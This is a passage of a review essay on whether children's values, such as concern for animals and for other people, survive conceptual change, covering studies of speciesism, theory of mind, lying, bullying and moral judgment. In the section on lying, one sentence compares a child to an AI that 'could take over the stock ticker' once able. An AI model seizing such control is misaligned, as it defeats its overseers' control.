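The children's answers hardly changed between the ages of five and nine. The correlation between age and favouring people was 0.12 for dogs and 0.04 for pigs, and neither was statistically significant. On most accounts, children rebuild their ideas of life and death during these years. A five-year-old who thinks that people who drown can come back might be expected to choose differently from a nine-year-old who knows that they can't, but there is little sign of this.

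These results do not establish that concern for animals survived the change, because Wilks and Caviola did not test what the children understood about life or death, so nobody knows which of them had acquired the newer concepts. As with the shared sweets, an average that stays level across ages could also hide children who changed in opposite directions. With 207 children, the result for dogs is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.25, which would be a modest drift towards favouring people.

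### Whether the result holds elsewhere

In *Children Value Animals More Than Adults Do*, Paruzel-Czachura and four colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in Poland with 170 children between six and nine and 178 adults. They replaced the boats with a runaway train and used Lego figures. Each participant had to send the train down one of two tracks, with people on one and dogs or chimpanzees on the other. All the children attended Catholic religion classes at school, which the researchers had some reason to expect would make them value animals less.

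The table gives the percentage in each country who saved one person when the alternative was one animal.

| Study | Animal | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilks and Caviola, United States | Dog | 35 | 85 |
| Wilks and Caviola, United States | Pig | 57 | 93 |
| Paruzel-Czachura, Poland | Dog | 58 | 83 |
| Paruzel-Czachura, Poland | Chimpanzee | 72 | 89 |

Polish children seem to favour people more than American children do, in large part because fewer of them chose not to decide. Only one Polish child did so, while more than a third of the American children did when the choice was between a person and a dog. Of the American children who did decide between the two, about 56 per cent saved the person, almost the same as in Poland. Age again made no detectable difference among the children.

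Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues also asked who should get a snack that everybody likes. Among the children, 71 per cent chose the dog and 16 per cent the person, but 61 per cent of the adults also chose the dog. People often feed dogs, and a dog can't buy its own snack, so the answers may be weak evidence of how much anyone values a dog's life.

These studies don't show why children favour people less than adults do. Adults might give weight to being human in itself, which psychologists and philosophers call speciesism, or to intelligence, which people have more of. Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Speciesist*, separated the two with a story about a magical snowfall that made some people and some monkeys very clever and others much less so. All of them could feel pain and emotions equally. Participants chose whom to save, and the researchers scored each choice from −1 for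 the person to 1 for the monkey.

When both the person and the monkey were clever, 64 American adults averaged −0.62 and 58 American children −0.14. In Spain, 91 adults averaged −0.60 and 94 children −0.18. Children and adults still differed when the person and the monkey were equally intelligent, so children seem to give less weight to species than adults do. In Spain the researchers also asked participants to choose between one person and five monkeys. Children leaned further towards the monkeys than adults did in all four versions of the choice, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

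Children who answer at random would also average near zero on this scale. This could explain the result for the American children, who averaged exactly zero when choosing between a clever person and a less clever one. But children in both countries tended to save a monkey that was cleverer than any human instead of a clever person (0.41 in the United States and 0.45 in Spain), which random answers would not produce. Children also had to pass questions about the story to take part. Children probably do care less about species membership, although these figures may exaggerate the difference.

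### When concern narrows

Children between five and nine already differ so much from adults that any change in individual children must come later. In *The Development of Speciesism*, McGuire, Palmer and Faber (2022) compared 119 British children, mostly between nine and eleven, with 181 students between 18 and 21 and 179 older adults. Participants rated statements such as "Animals are worth less than humans" on a scale from 1 to 7. The children averaged 2.0, the students 2.6 and the older adults 2.4.

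The age differences depended on the animal. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how well people should treat dogs, pigs and other people. All three age groups gave dogs about 4.6. For pigs, the children gave 4.5, the students 4.0 and the older adults 4.2. Adults seem to care about dogs as much as children do, but to care less than children do about animals that people eat.

In a further task, participants put a picture of a pig, cow or chicken in a box marked food, pet or object. Of those who chose food or pet, 51 per cent of the children chose food, compared with 67 per cent of the students and 80 per cent of the older adults. However, the question was what people do with the animal, so the answers may reflect children's knowledge of farming rather than their approval of it. Adults who chose food tended to score higher on speciesism and to find eating meat more acceptable, but there was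 no such connection among children.

McGuire and colleagues had planned to include adolescents, but the Covid lockdown prevented it. In *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age*, McGuire, Bagus and colleagues (2025) did include them, studying 100 children aged nine to eleven, 76 adolescents and 113 adults, also in Britain. They asked participants how acceptable it is to eat animals and grouped them by their answers.

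| Age group | Acceptable | Undecided | Not acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children (9–11) | 39% | 41% | 20% |
| Adolescents (12–17) | 70% | 24% | 7% |
| Adults (19–78) | 56% | 27% | 18% |

The adolescents also scored higher on speciesism than the children or the adults. Children and adults did not differ significantly, which seems to contradict the earlier study. But the speciesism analysis used only about 200 of the 289 participants, and its margins of error suggest that perhaps fifteen of them were children. That is too few to show much about the gap between children and adults. The comparison between adolescents and adults used much larger groups.

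The earlier comparison of four explanations associated gaps like a dip in adolescence with relearning. Perhaps many people stop objecting to meat at thirteen and some object again as adults, for new reasons. But only five adolescents objected to eating animals, and nobody knows whether the twenty adults who objected had also done so as children. Some may have first objected as adults.

Concern may start to narrow before adolescence. Caviola and colleagues cite research that asked children how much they cared about various beings. Five-year-olds put more animals at the centre of their concern, while ten-year-olds put more people there and placed animals nearer the edge. According to Wilks and Caviola, an earlier study from the same line of research found that older children cared about a wider range of things, including animals, but cared most about people. Both findings can be true, because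 a child can come to care a little about many more beings while caring most about fewer of them. Whether her concern for animals has then weakened depends on whether one counts the animals she cares about or compares them with people. The boat task requires that comparison, whereas ratings allow a child to value everyone highly.

### What children know about meat

Most children eat meat, including many who would save ten pigs rather than one person. This may not show that they are insincere, since a child who doesn't know that bacon comes from a pig can love both without conflict. McGuire, Bagus and colleagues cite research by Hahn and colleagues in which young children often made mistakes about where meat comes from, and another study in which parents were reluctant to discuss it.

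When a child learns that meat comes from animals, his fondness for animals conflicts with his fondness for meat. The new knowledge doesn't determine which will give way. Some children stop eating meat. In a study described by McGuire, Bagus and colleagues, Hussar and Harris interviewed American children aged six to ten who had become vegetarians although their parents ate meat. The children said they had done it out of concern for animals, yet they thought it acceptable for other people to eat meat if those people had not made the same commitment.

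These children are good evidence against the idea that concern for animals always comes from parental teaching, because they extended that concern to a case where their parents set the opposite example. It is less clear that an earlier value caused their decision, since they explained it afterwards and a friend, a teacher or a film may have influenced them. They are also unusual, because in most families the child learns about meat and goes on eating it.

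In the 2025 study, adolescents and adults were more likely than children to argue that eating meat is natural or necessary, or that it is acceptable if the slaughter is humane, and less likely to talk about animal welfare. The researchers discuss an account by Piazza, Simpson and McGuire in which children have little need for such arguments because they know little about how farms produce food. As they learn more, they feel a conflict between caring about animals and eating them, which they can resolve by giving up meat or by finding a justification. If this is right, children's concern for animals doesn't vanish in adolescence, because without it they would have no need for a justification.

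### Biology or social learning

Learning biology probably doesn't explain the fall in concern. The boat experiments found almost no change during the years when children learn that people and other animals have similar bodies, and the larger change seems to come later. The fall also doesn't seem to come from a belief that animals feel less. In the American study, children and adults gave similar ratings of how intelligent people, dogs and pigs are and how much they can feel. In Poland, adults rated dogs' and chimpanzees' ability to feel higher than children did, and saw a smaller difference between animals and people, but still gave people higher priority.

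Beliefs about animals' minds do make some difference. Among Americans of all ages and Polish adults, those who saw a wider gap in intelligence between people and animals favoured people more strongly. This explains some of the variation within a group, but not why children and adults who rate intelligence similarly differ in how strongly they favour people.

American children who were regularly around dogs also favoured people over dogs less than other children did, scoring −2.3 on the scale for this preference compared with 2.4. The smaller second study, of children aged seven to nine, found a difference in the same direction that was not statistically significant, and the Polish study found no clear effect. Families that like animals are more likely to own a dog, so the dog may not be the cause of the difference.

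That leaves social learning as the better explanation, and most of these researchers favour it. Wilks and Caviola suggest that adolescents absorb a common belief that humans are special, perhaps as they notice how people use animals. In a review of the research, *The development of humans' moral views of other animals*, McGuire, Piazza and colleagues (2026) also connect adults' human-centred judgments with the use of animals as a resource. The pattern for dogs and pigs fits this explanation well, since a general loss of feeling for animals would have affected both. But the evidence is indirect, because none of these studies observed anyone teaching the belief to a child. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues go too far in concluding from their results that speciesism is acquired and not innate, since many innate tendencies appear only in adolescence.

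Comparisons between ages also cannot separate the effects of growing older from those of being born at a different time. In both the American and the Polish samples, older adults tended to favour people more than younger adults did. Wilks and Caviola think this may reflect a shift between generations, helped by the animal rights movement of the 1970s. If so, part of the difference between a seven-year-old and a forty-year-old comes from when they were born, and today's children may never think as today's adults do. The gap between British children and students is harder to explain this way, because only about nine years separate them. But the students were at university and answered online, while the children answered at school, and these differences may have contributed to the gap.

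The decline in concern for animals may therefore be smaller than it looks, and some of it may not reflect a change in any individual child. It is still a problem for the claim that children's values survive changes in their concepts. The most obvious change in concern for animals appears to happen when children learn what people use animals for, and so come to classify them in a new way, as food. A value can survive a major change in children's understanding of biology and still weaken when they learn that people eat animals.

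### Plants

The new biology puts plants in the same category as animals, so plants offer a cleaner test. If children care about animals because animals are alive, some of that concern should spread to plants when children learn that plants are alive too. If they care because animals have faces, or feel pain, or are good company, learning that plants are alive gives them no reason to care about plants.

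Karen Hussar and Jared Horvath found that children of primary-school age judged harming nature to be worse than bad manners but not as bad as harming another person. When Peter Kahn interviewed children about pollution, most thought it wrong to throw rubbish into a river. But their reasons were mostly about people, such as that someone might drink the water, and they seldom said that nature matters for its own sake. So a child who refuses to damage a neighbour's plants may be concerned about the neighbour rather than the plants.

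This looks more like a rule about plants, or concern for the people who use them, than the feeling that makes a child save a dog. It isn't evidence that children cared about animals because animals are alive. Adults tell children not to pick flowers, so children can have that rule long before they know that flowers are alive. To find out whether learning biology adds anything, a researcher would have to ask the same children about trees and flowers before and after they learned it.

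## Longitudinal and training studies of theory of mind and care for others

Researchers have come closer to this design with children's ideas of other people than with their ideas of plants. They have tested the same children repeatedly in the years when theory of mind changes, and have taught it to some children and not to others. The concept is also more closely tied to the value in question, care for others. A girl who cares about her brother needs some idea of what he wants, feels and thinks, so a change in her idea of minds may change what caring for him involves.

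### The false-belief task

The best-known test of theory of mind is a story that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983. A boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and leaves the room to play. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to a drawer. The experimenter asks where Maxi will look for it when he comes back. Four- and five-year-olds often correctly say the cupboard. Three-year-olds typically say the drawer, as though Maxi knew what they know.

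Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, combined 178 studies of this and similar tasks. The results count against critics' suspicion that the tasks were hard for reasons unrelated to beliefs, as Piaget's search for the hidden toy had been. Children of 41 months or younger did worse than chance, so they were making a consistent mistake instead of guessing. Children of 48 months or older did better than chance. On the fitted curve, the odds of a correct answer nearly triple with each year of age, which gives about 33 per cent correct on a child's third birthday, 50 per cent at 44 months and 81 per cent on the fifth birthday.

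Children do better on the story if someone moves the chocolate in order to trick Maxi, if they move it themselves, or if someone has eaten it, so that it is no longer in the drawer to distract them. Each of these changes roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer, but helps older and younger children about equally. Even when the chocolate was gone, or when the experimenter told the children what Maxi believed, the youngest only rose to the level of guessing. Children in different countries also made the same shift from wrong to right answers at different speeds. At the age when American children answered correctly half the time, Australian children did so 69 per cent of the time and Japanese children 40 per cent.

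Another version is about the child's own earlier belief. A child sees a crayon box, says that there are crayons in it, opens it and finds sweets. The experimenter then asks what the child thought was inside before opening it. Three-year-olds usually answer "sweets", and they make this mistake about their own beliefs about as often as about other people's. This is a kind of retrospective labelling, of a belief rather than a value. It is a good reason not to rely on what young children say they used to care about.

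Wellman and colleagues conclude that children go through a real conceptual change in how they understand minds. A three-year-old already understands that Maxi wants chocolate, which connects a person to a thing in the world. To understand what Maxi believes, she also has to see that he has a picture of the world in his mind, and that the picture can be wrong.

On this account, the child adds a concept of belief to the concept of desire she already has and keeps using. If her affection for her brother rests on what he wants and how he feels, it could survive the change intact, because she still has the concepts it depends on. She does learn something new about how to help him. When he heads for the cupboard and she knows the chocolate is in the drawer, she can now see that he is mistaken and decide whether to correct him. The change also affects how children judge people who do harm by accident.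 But it is a milder test for a value attached to other people's wants and feelings than separating the concepts of weight and density would be for a child's love of heavy things.

### Whether infants already understand beliefs

Some psychologists think children understand false beliefs long before they can answer questions about Maxi. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* describes an experiment with 15-month-olds that Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported in 2005. The infants saw an actor leave a toy in one place, and the toy moved while she was away. They looked longer when she searched in the toy's new place than when she searched where she had left it. Onishi and Baillargeon took the longer looks as a sign of surprise and concluded that the infants expected her to act on her false belief. Others think the infants predicted what she would do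 from something simpler than an idea of belief.

If Onishi and Baillargeon are right, the shift at four may only be a change in how well children handle questions. In that case, children's concepts would not be restructured at that age, so the shift could not show whether their kindness survives a restructuring. Similarly, the finding that babies expect hidden objects to persist meant that children did not restructure their concept of objects later.

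The evidence has since become weaker. Much of it came from studies that record where a child looks before an actor moves, assuming that the child looks where they expect the actor to go. An influential 2007 study by Southgate, Senju and Csibra found that two-year-olds looked where someone with a false belief would go. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), including two of the original researchers, repeated the study with 160 toddlers, keeping as close as they could to the original films. Only about half the toddlers looked to the right place when the actor had no false belief, so the method could not test whether they understood false beliefs. *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* reports two experiments in which young children either showed no preference or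 looked more towards the wrong door.

A consortium called ManyBabies 2 then brought supporters and critics together, including Baillargeon, to design a better test. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports the consortium's first results, from 521 toddlers between 18 and 27 months and 703 adults. The consortium started with the difference between knowing and not knowing, which is easier than false belief.

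Participants watched films in which a bear chases a mouse through a forked tunnel that leads to two boxes. In one film, the bear sees the mouse hide in a box, move to the other box and stay there. In the other film, the bear is behind a door and sees none of this. The bear then enters the tunnel, and for four seconds an eye-tracker records which exit the viewer watches. Someone who tracks what the bear knows should look towards the mouse's box if the bear saw the mouse hide, and favour neither side if it did not.

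One of the researchers, Zimmer (2025), included the full manuscript in a doctoral dissertation, *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*. The manuscript's statistical estimates imply roughly these shares of looking time.

| Share of looking time at the exit nearest the mouse | Bear saw the mouse hide | Bear did not see |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 58% | 38% |
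| Toddlers | 56% | 66% |

The adults behaved as expected, but the toddlers looked towards the mouse more when the bear could not have known where it was. Schuwerk and colleagues call the result puzzling. One explanation they suggest is that toddlers may have forgotten the first box by the end of the film in which the bear sees nothing, which is slightly longer. The toddlers did anticipate where the bear would go in simpler films, so the method worked better than earlier ones. However, it is hard to conclude that toddlers don't understand knowledge, since a child who ignored what the bear knew should have looked the same way in both films.

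Another study in Zimmer's dissertation used where children looked as its measure. In it, 27-month-olds distinguished the words "know" and "think", and favoured "know". This is well short of understanding that someone can be wrong, but it gives some support to the idea that the change at four starts developing much earlier.

Others doubt the age of four for different reasons. Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues (2021), in *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*, argue that Maxi's story is hard because people, and especially young children, tend to let what they know affect their view of what others think. Among three- to six-year-olds, the younger children passed as often as the older ones when the task didn't require them to overcome this tendency. Wellman and colleagues could not fully test this, because they left out tasks in which the true state of affairs was unknown. By contrast, Pesch,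 Semenov and Carlson (2020), in *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind*, suggest that passing the standard task may not show a full understanding of belief, because four- and five-year-olds fail some modified versions, including some in which the character's belief is true.

Children's answers about false beliefs change between ages three and five, and the infant studies no longer give a strong reason to think that children had the concept all along. It is less clear that the change is a single restructuring at a particular age. This makes it hard to sort children into before and after groups, as any study of whether their kindness survived the change would need to do.

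### Helping before and after

Children help other people well before they can pass false-belief tests like the one about Maxi. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello reported in 2006 that 18-month-olds will help a stranger, for instance by handing him something he can't reach. Some researchers trace this back further, to infants who seem to prefer characters that help others. By the time children acquire the concept of belief, they already have some concern for other people, which may or may not survive the change.

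The natural next step is to follow such children until they are five or six. Paz, Davidov and colleagues (2023), in *Prosocial behavior in toddlerhood and early childhood*, tested 151 children at 18 months and again at 36 months on helping, comforting and sharing. Psychologists call all three prosocial behaviour, meaning voluntary acts that benefit someone else. Testing the same children twice is the right kind of design, but both ages are earlier than the shift. Research on older children mostly compares those who understand minds better with those who understand them less well.

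Imuta, Henry and colleagues (2016), in *Theory of mind and prosocial behavior in childhood*, combined 76 such studies with 6,432 children between two and twelve. Children who scored higher on theory of mind also tended to score higher on prosocial behaviour, with a correlation of 0.19. The two measures therefore share under 4 per cent of their variance (0.19 squared), and the rest of the variation in prosocial scores is associated with other things, including errors in the tests. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 56 in 100 children with above-average theory of mind would also be above average in prosocial behaviour, compared with 44 in 100 other children.

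Measurement error makes the link look weaker than it is. Suppose each test had a reliability of 0.7, which would be ordinary for measures of young children. The true correlation would then be about 0.27, and the shared variance still only about 7 per cent. Most of what makes one child kinder than another seems to have little to do with how well she understands minds.

This fits the idea that children's concern for others rests on something other than the concept of belief, and so could persist when that concept changes. If acquiring the concept disrupted kindness until adults retaught it, children who had just acquired the concept should be less kind than those who had not, but the pooled correlation leans slightly the other way. A brief dip in each child, however, would hardly affect an average over ten years of childhood. *Prosocial Behavior in Toddlerhood* also points out that only seven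 of the 76 studies included children under three, so the research provides little information about kindness before the shift.

In several studies, theory of mind predicts how children behave later. *False-Belief Understanding and Language Ability Mediate the Relationship between Emotion Comprehension* cites a study of three- to six-year-olds in which theory of mind predicted how prosocial parents rated their children, and another in which five- to seven-year-olds with better theory of mind were more prosocial and later got on better with other children. These results make it unlikely that acquiring a theory of mind generally reduces concern for others. They do not show that it produces that concern, since parents who talk a lot about what people feel may encourage both.

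### The same children over many years

A few studies follow children for much longer. Nancy Eisenberg and her colleagues observed children in preschool and kept assessing them into early adulthood. They reported in 1999 that those who shared spontaneously in preschool tended to be more prosocial later. Most of the conceptual changes of childhood happen over that period, so this is some of the best evidence that a disposition to care about others can last.

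Two objections from the earlier discussion of continuity apply here. Connecting a four-year-old who gives away a toy with an adult who describes herself as sympathetic assumes heterotypic continuity, though that assumption is more plausible for this link than for many of those Petersen criticised. The child may also have stayed considerate because a considerate family taught her again at every age.

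*Co-occurring Trajectories of Direct Aggression and Prosocial Behaviors in Childhood* reviews studies that group children by how their behaviour develops over time. These studies most consistently find three groups, with low, moderate and high levels of prosocial behaviour, and most children are in the moderate group. Researchers disagree about whether children on average become more or less prosocial. Some kinds of helping may increase as children get better at taking another person's point of view, while others decline as children become more selective about whom they help. The groups suggest that differences between children last for years. This is stability in Bornstein's sense, and it doesn't show that each child's kindness stayed the same.

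Researchers can also ask children directly what matters to them. Psychologists often sort values into four broad kinds: concern for others, personal success, openness to change, and keeping to tradition and security. Adults' values follow a familiar pattern in which, for example, someone who gives great importance to caring for others usually gives less to getting ahead. *Value incoherence precedes value change* reports that children in middle childhood are more likely than older ones to rate all values as moderately important. Over time their ratings spread apart and come to resemble the adult pattern, especially between the ages of six and ten. The paper's main claim is that a poorly organised set of values tends to come before a change in values.

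A boy of six who rates kindness, success and obedience about equally hasn't yet ranked them. If he puts kindness first at ten, he has neither kept nor abandoned an earlier ranking. He may have cared about kindness all along, but no record made at six would show that he cared about it more than success. Studies of value priorities in middle childhood may therefore underestimate how long children's concern for particular people or things lasts, and overestimate how much of a value system they had at the start.

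Few adults are rebuilding their basic concepts, so they provide a useful comparison for children. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* follows Germans who were 21 on average in 1990. In young adulthood, their ratings of the four kinds of value correlated at about 0.5 from one survey to the next, which means the two sets of ratings shared only about a quarter of their variance. The correlations were mostly higher by their forties. A correlation of 0.5 in children over a similar period would therefore not show that conceptual change had disturbed their values.

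### Lying and bullying

Understanding other people's beliefs also makes it possible to manipulate them. A child who wants to hide that she broke a vase can tell her father that the cat did it only if she has some idea that her words could make him believe something false.

Theory of mind can be taught, so training experiments can test whether the new concept leads to lying. *Training Children's Theory-of-Mind* (2016) combined 45 controlled studies of 1,529 children and found that training raised scores by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The average trained child did better than about 77 per cent of untrained ones. The children's average age was just over five, so many were past the usual age for understanding Maxi's mistake, and some of the gain probably came from practice rather than a new concept.

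In 2015, Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues reported that training in theory of mind led young children who had been honest to start lying. Of the existing studies, this comes closest to an experiment in which a new concept undoes good conduct. It is stronger evidence than any of the correlations because the researchers changed the children's concept through training.

The training may not have made the children value honesty less, because they may never have valued it. A three-year-old who points to the right cup when someone asks where the sweet is may not know that she could do anything else. She may have wanted to keep the sweet both before and after the training, which gave her a better way to act on that wish. She would then resemble Armstrong's AI once it could take over the stock ticker. To distinguish a lost value from a missing ability, the researchers would need to know how the children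 felt about lying before the training, for instance whether they objected when someone else lied to them.

The link between understanding false beliefs and lying is also less direct than the training result suggests. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, tested 97 Chinese children three times over about eight months, starting at an average age of nearly four. Children who understood that people can want different things, or that someone who hasn't seen something may not know about it, went on to lie more. So did children who were better at holding back an impulse. Understanding false beliefs did not predict later lying. Lying predicted a better understanding of how beliefs affect emotions, so children may learn about minds partly by trying to deceive people. Training that covers several of these skills could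 lead children to lie even if learning about false beliefs is not the cause.

Children with a better theory of mind do not always behave worse. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* cites a study in which preschoolers with higher theory of mind scores were less likely to cheat at a guessing game, although other research links such scores to more frequent and more skilful lying. Children also lie to help others. In *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a version of hide-and-seek in which 109 Chinese children aged three to five could lie so that somebody else would gain something. Older children told more of these lies, and children who understood false beliefs also tended to tell more of them. The same new ability can therefore help some children act on selfish wishes and help others act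 on concern for a friend.

In 1999, Jon Sutton and his colleagues argued that some bullies may understand very well how much they hurt others, since spreading rumours or turning a group against someone takes skill at reading minds. Psychologists had previously thought that children bully because they lack this understanding. *A Meta-Analytic Review on the Social–Emotional Intelligence Correlates* (Imuta, Song and colleagues, 2022) combined 128 studies of bullying with 187,454 children and adolescents. On average, bullies were neither better nor worse than others at theory of mind. Bullying was associated with lower empathy, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.22, which account for 1 to 5 per cent of the variance. Defending victims was associated with both better theory of mind and more empathy, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.32.

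Sutton was right that bullies need not be poor at reading minds, though the averages don't support the idea that they are generally good at it. The findings for empathy are a little less secure, because researchers mostly measure theory of mind with tasks but empathy with questionnaires, and a boy who bullies may describe himself as tough whatever he feels. Still, the pattern fits the idea that understanding people and caring about them are partly separate, so that a child can come to understand people better without caring about them more or less.

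The relation between theory of mind and care for others may also change with age. In *A Mind-Reader Does Not Always Have Deontological Moral Judgments and Prosocial Behavior*, an unfamiliar experimenter asked participants to do an extra task and told them they could refuse. Children with better theory of mind were more likely to help, but adolescents with better theory of mind were less likely to. The adolescents may have been better at guessing that refusing would have no consequences. In *Developmental Differences in Prosocial Behavior Between Preschool and Late Elementary School*, Flook, Zahn-Waxler and Davidson (2019) compared 46 preschoolers with 52 children of about ten and found a milder change. The younger children shared fairly evenly with different people, while the older ones gave more to some than to others. As with concern for animals, we can describe this as caring less about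 some people or as learning to distinguish between them.

### Deaf children and late theory of mind

Some deaf children learn about minds late, which provides a natural experiment. *Training deaf college students to improve their theory of mind* cites research in which this delay lasted, in some respects, until age 12 or 13. The likely cause is too little conversation. According to the same paper, deaf people with hearing parents have less conversation at home than those with deaf parents, who may eventually match hearing people in theory of mind. Even at college, deaf students did worse than hearing students on sarcasm and on harder tasks about beliefs.

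If children need to understand beliefs in order to care about others, deaf children who are late to understand beliefs should also develop empathy late. If caring has a separate basis, they should start comforting and helping others at the usual age.

The evidence is mixed. *Low Empathy in Deaf and Hard of Hearing (Pre)Adolescents* reports that deaf and hard-of-hearing children around the start of adolescence have less empathy than their hearing peers. It also cites a study that found no difference in empathic behaviour between hearing children and children aged one to five with cochlear implants, devices that give some hearing by stimulating the auditory nerve. At first sight, deaf children seem to start with the same concern for others as hearing children and fall behind later.

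However, the early result is weaker than it looks. The children were so young that researchers could assess only whether they responded to other people's feelings, not whether they understood them. In another study, toddlers with implants did as well as hearing children on early tests of theory of mind and fell behind only on harder ones such as false belief. If the same was true of the children in the empathy study, their understanding of minds had not yet fallen behind, so their normal empathy can't show that empathy is independent of that understanding.

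The lower empathy of older deaf children is also hard to interpret, because a shortage of conversation deprives a child of more than the concept of belief. Deaf preadolescents are worse at recognising and naming emotions, which alone could lower their empathy scores. *Empathy Development in Preschoolers With/Without Hearing Loss* describes how background noise gives children with hearing loss partial or distorted information, even when they use hearing aids or implants. A girl who misses half of what her parents say will hear less about what other people believe and fewer explanations of why she should be kind to her sister. Persistence can explain her lower empathy if she still cares but can't always tell when someone is upset, and relearning can explain it if she has missed some of the teaching.

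Martín, Figueroa and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Development in Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Individuals*, note that earlier diagnosis and better devices may have narrowed the differences that older studies found.

Children who sign well but still acquire theory of mind late would provide a better test. *Theory of Mind and Reading Comprehension in Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Signing Children* (Holmer, Heimann and Rudner, 2016) describes 13 such children at Swedish state schools for deaf children. Their sign language was appropriate to their age, and they developed theory of mind in the usual order but later than hearing children do. If such children comfort a crying classmate as readily as hearing children of their age, their concern probably doesn't depend on understanding false beliefs. A researcher would need to study many more than 13 of them and watch what they do instead of giving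 them a questionnaire.

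## Story experiments on how moral judgment changes

In the studies described so far, the concept that changed was separate from the value that might have survived. A girl can change her idea of what a mind is and still care about her brother. The two are harder to tell apart when the concept is itself moral. If her idea of what makes somebody naughty changes between the ages of four and eight, what she disapproves of changes too, and it isn't obvious that there was a separate value that could have stayed the same. Psychologists have studied this change for almost a century, mostly by telling children short stories about damage and asking whom they blame.

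### Piaget's cups

In 1932, Piaget published a study in which he told children pairs of stories. In the best-known pair, John opens a door, not knowing there are fifteen cups behind it, and breaks them all. Henry breaks one cup while trying to get at some jam he is not supposed to have. Piaget asked which boy was naughtier. Margoni and Surian (2016), in *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments*, report that children of six and seven chose the boy who did more damage, while older children chose the one with the worse intention. Others put the turning point at about eight or ten. Psychologists call this change the outcome-to-intention shift.

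Piaget thought that the shift from judging by results to judging by intentions was part of a larger change in what morality means to a child. A young child thinks stealing is wrong because her father says so. She takes punishment as the sign that an act is wrong, and bad results are what usually get punished, so she judges by results. Later, through cooperating with other children, she comes to think that stealing is wrong because she wouldn't want people to steal from her. She then has to consider how other people see things, and starts to judge them by what they meant to do. On this account, her value changed along with her concept, from obedience to mutual respect.

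Piaget's stories about broken cups are a poor test of whether young children consider intentions. Neither child in the stories means to break anything, so they contrast an innocent accident with an accident during some mischief. The stories also differ in the number of cups broken, and the child being tested has to remember both stories to compare them. When later researchers simplified the task, even three-year-olds took intentions into account, though older children did so more.

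### Wrongness and punishment

Cushman, Sheketoff, Carey and colleagues (2013), in *The development of intent-based moral judgment*, tested 293 children aged four to eight at a science museum in Boston. Each child heard two stories, one about an accident and one about a failed attempt to do harm. In one set, Jack throws a ball towards the box where it belongs but hits and breaks his mother's mirror. Cliff throws a ball at the mirror to break it, but the ball lands in the box. The experimenter checked that the child knew what the boy had wanted and what had happened, then asked whether the boy should be punished and whether he was "a bad, naughty boy". The researchers left out any story a child had misunderstood, which removed 28 per cent of the four-year-olds' responses.

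Counting only the first story each child heard, older children blamed the accidental offender much less than younger ones did (a correlation with age of −0.40). About 70 per cent of children at every age condemned the failed attempt. Four-year-olds therefore already disapproved of a boy who tried to do harm and failed, but had yet to learn to excuse one who did harm by accident.

The results for the second story were the reverse. Blame for accidents hardly varied with age, but blame for failed attempts rose with age (a correlation of 0.43), because the youngest children who had just heard about an accident mostly did not blame the character for the failed attempt. The researchers tentatively suggest that the first story draws a child's attention to one feature, such as the broken mirror, and that she then looks for it in the second. If a four-year-old's opinion of Cliff depends on whether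 she has just heard about Jack, neither answer is a reliable guide to what she values.

Children also answered the two questions differently. When they answered only one question about one story, 53 per cent would punish the boy who had an accident, but only 34 per cent called him naughty. For the failed attempt, 56 per cent would punish the boy and 77 per cent called him naughty. Children relied more on the result when deciding on punishment and more on the intention when judging naughtiness. The researchers measured this gap by adding the differences for the two stories. They found no gap at age four, but one of 26 percentage points at five, which grew steadily to 46 at eight.

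This resembles how children come to separate weight from density. Four-year-olds seem to have one idea that covers both being naughty and deserving punishment, and older children have two. Cushman and colleagues think the new idea of wrongness comes first and then limits whom children are willing to punish. They argue that if the shift were due only to better theory of mind or self-control, both judgments should change together, because both require a child to consider what the boy wanted.

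They give two pieces of evidence for this order. First, when they adjusted statistically for children's answers about naughtiness, the link between age and excusing accidents from punishment almost vanished. Those answers accounted for 98 per cent of the link, or 75 per cent when they counted only first stories. Answers about punishment accounted for less than 30 per cent of the link between age and answers about naughtiness. Second, children were less willing to punish an accident if they had just judged whether the boy was naughty (30 per cent, against 52 per cent when they judged punishment first). Judging punishment first made little difference to whether they called him naughty. The effect of judging naughtiness first was clear from the age of six and probably present at five, but not at four.

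The statistical argument is weaker than it looks. The researchers tested each child only once, so they did not observe any child change one judgment before the other. The lopsided result could also arise if children were less consistent about punishment, since their answers about it would then follow age less closely even if both ideas changed together. A preliminary check gave some sign of this. All the four-year-olds who had understood the story called a boy who broke the mirror on purpose naughty, but only 70 per cent would punish him.

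### The cupcake in the bag

The mirror stories are about what a boy wants. A person can also do harm because of a false belief, and a child has to understand that he was mistaken to excuse him. In *The Accidental Transgressor*, Killen, Mulvey and colleagues (2011) gave 162 children aged about 3.5, 5.5 and 7.5 a standard false-belief task, a simple story about deliberate harm, and a story that combined the two. In the combined story, a boy helps his teacher clear the tables and throws away a paper bag, not knowing that another child's cupcake is inside.

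Children who didn't understand what the boy believed were more likely to think he meant badly and to want him punished. But Ochoa, Rodini and Moses point out in *False Belief Understanding and Moral Judgment in Young Children* that most five-year-olds in the study knew what the boy thought was in the bag and still rated his intention as neutral. Children generally didn't say he meant well until they were seven or eight.

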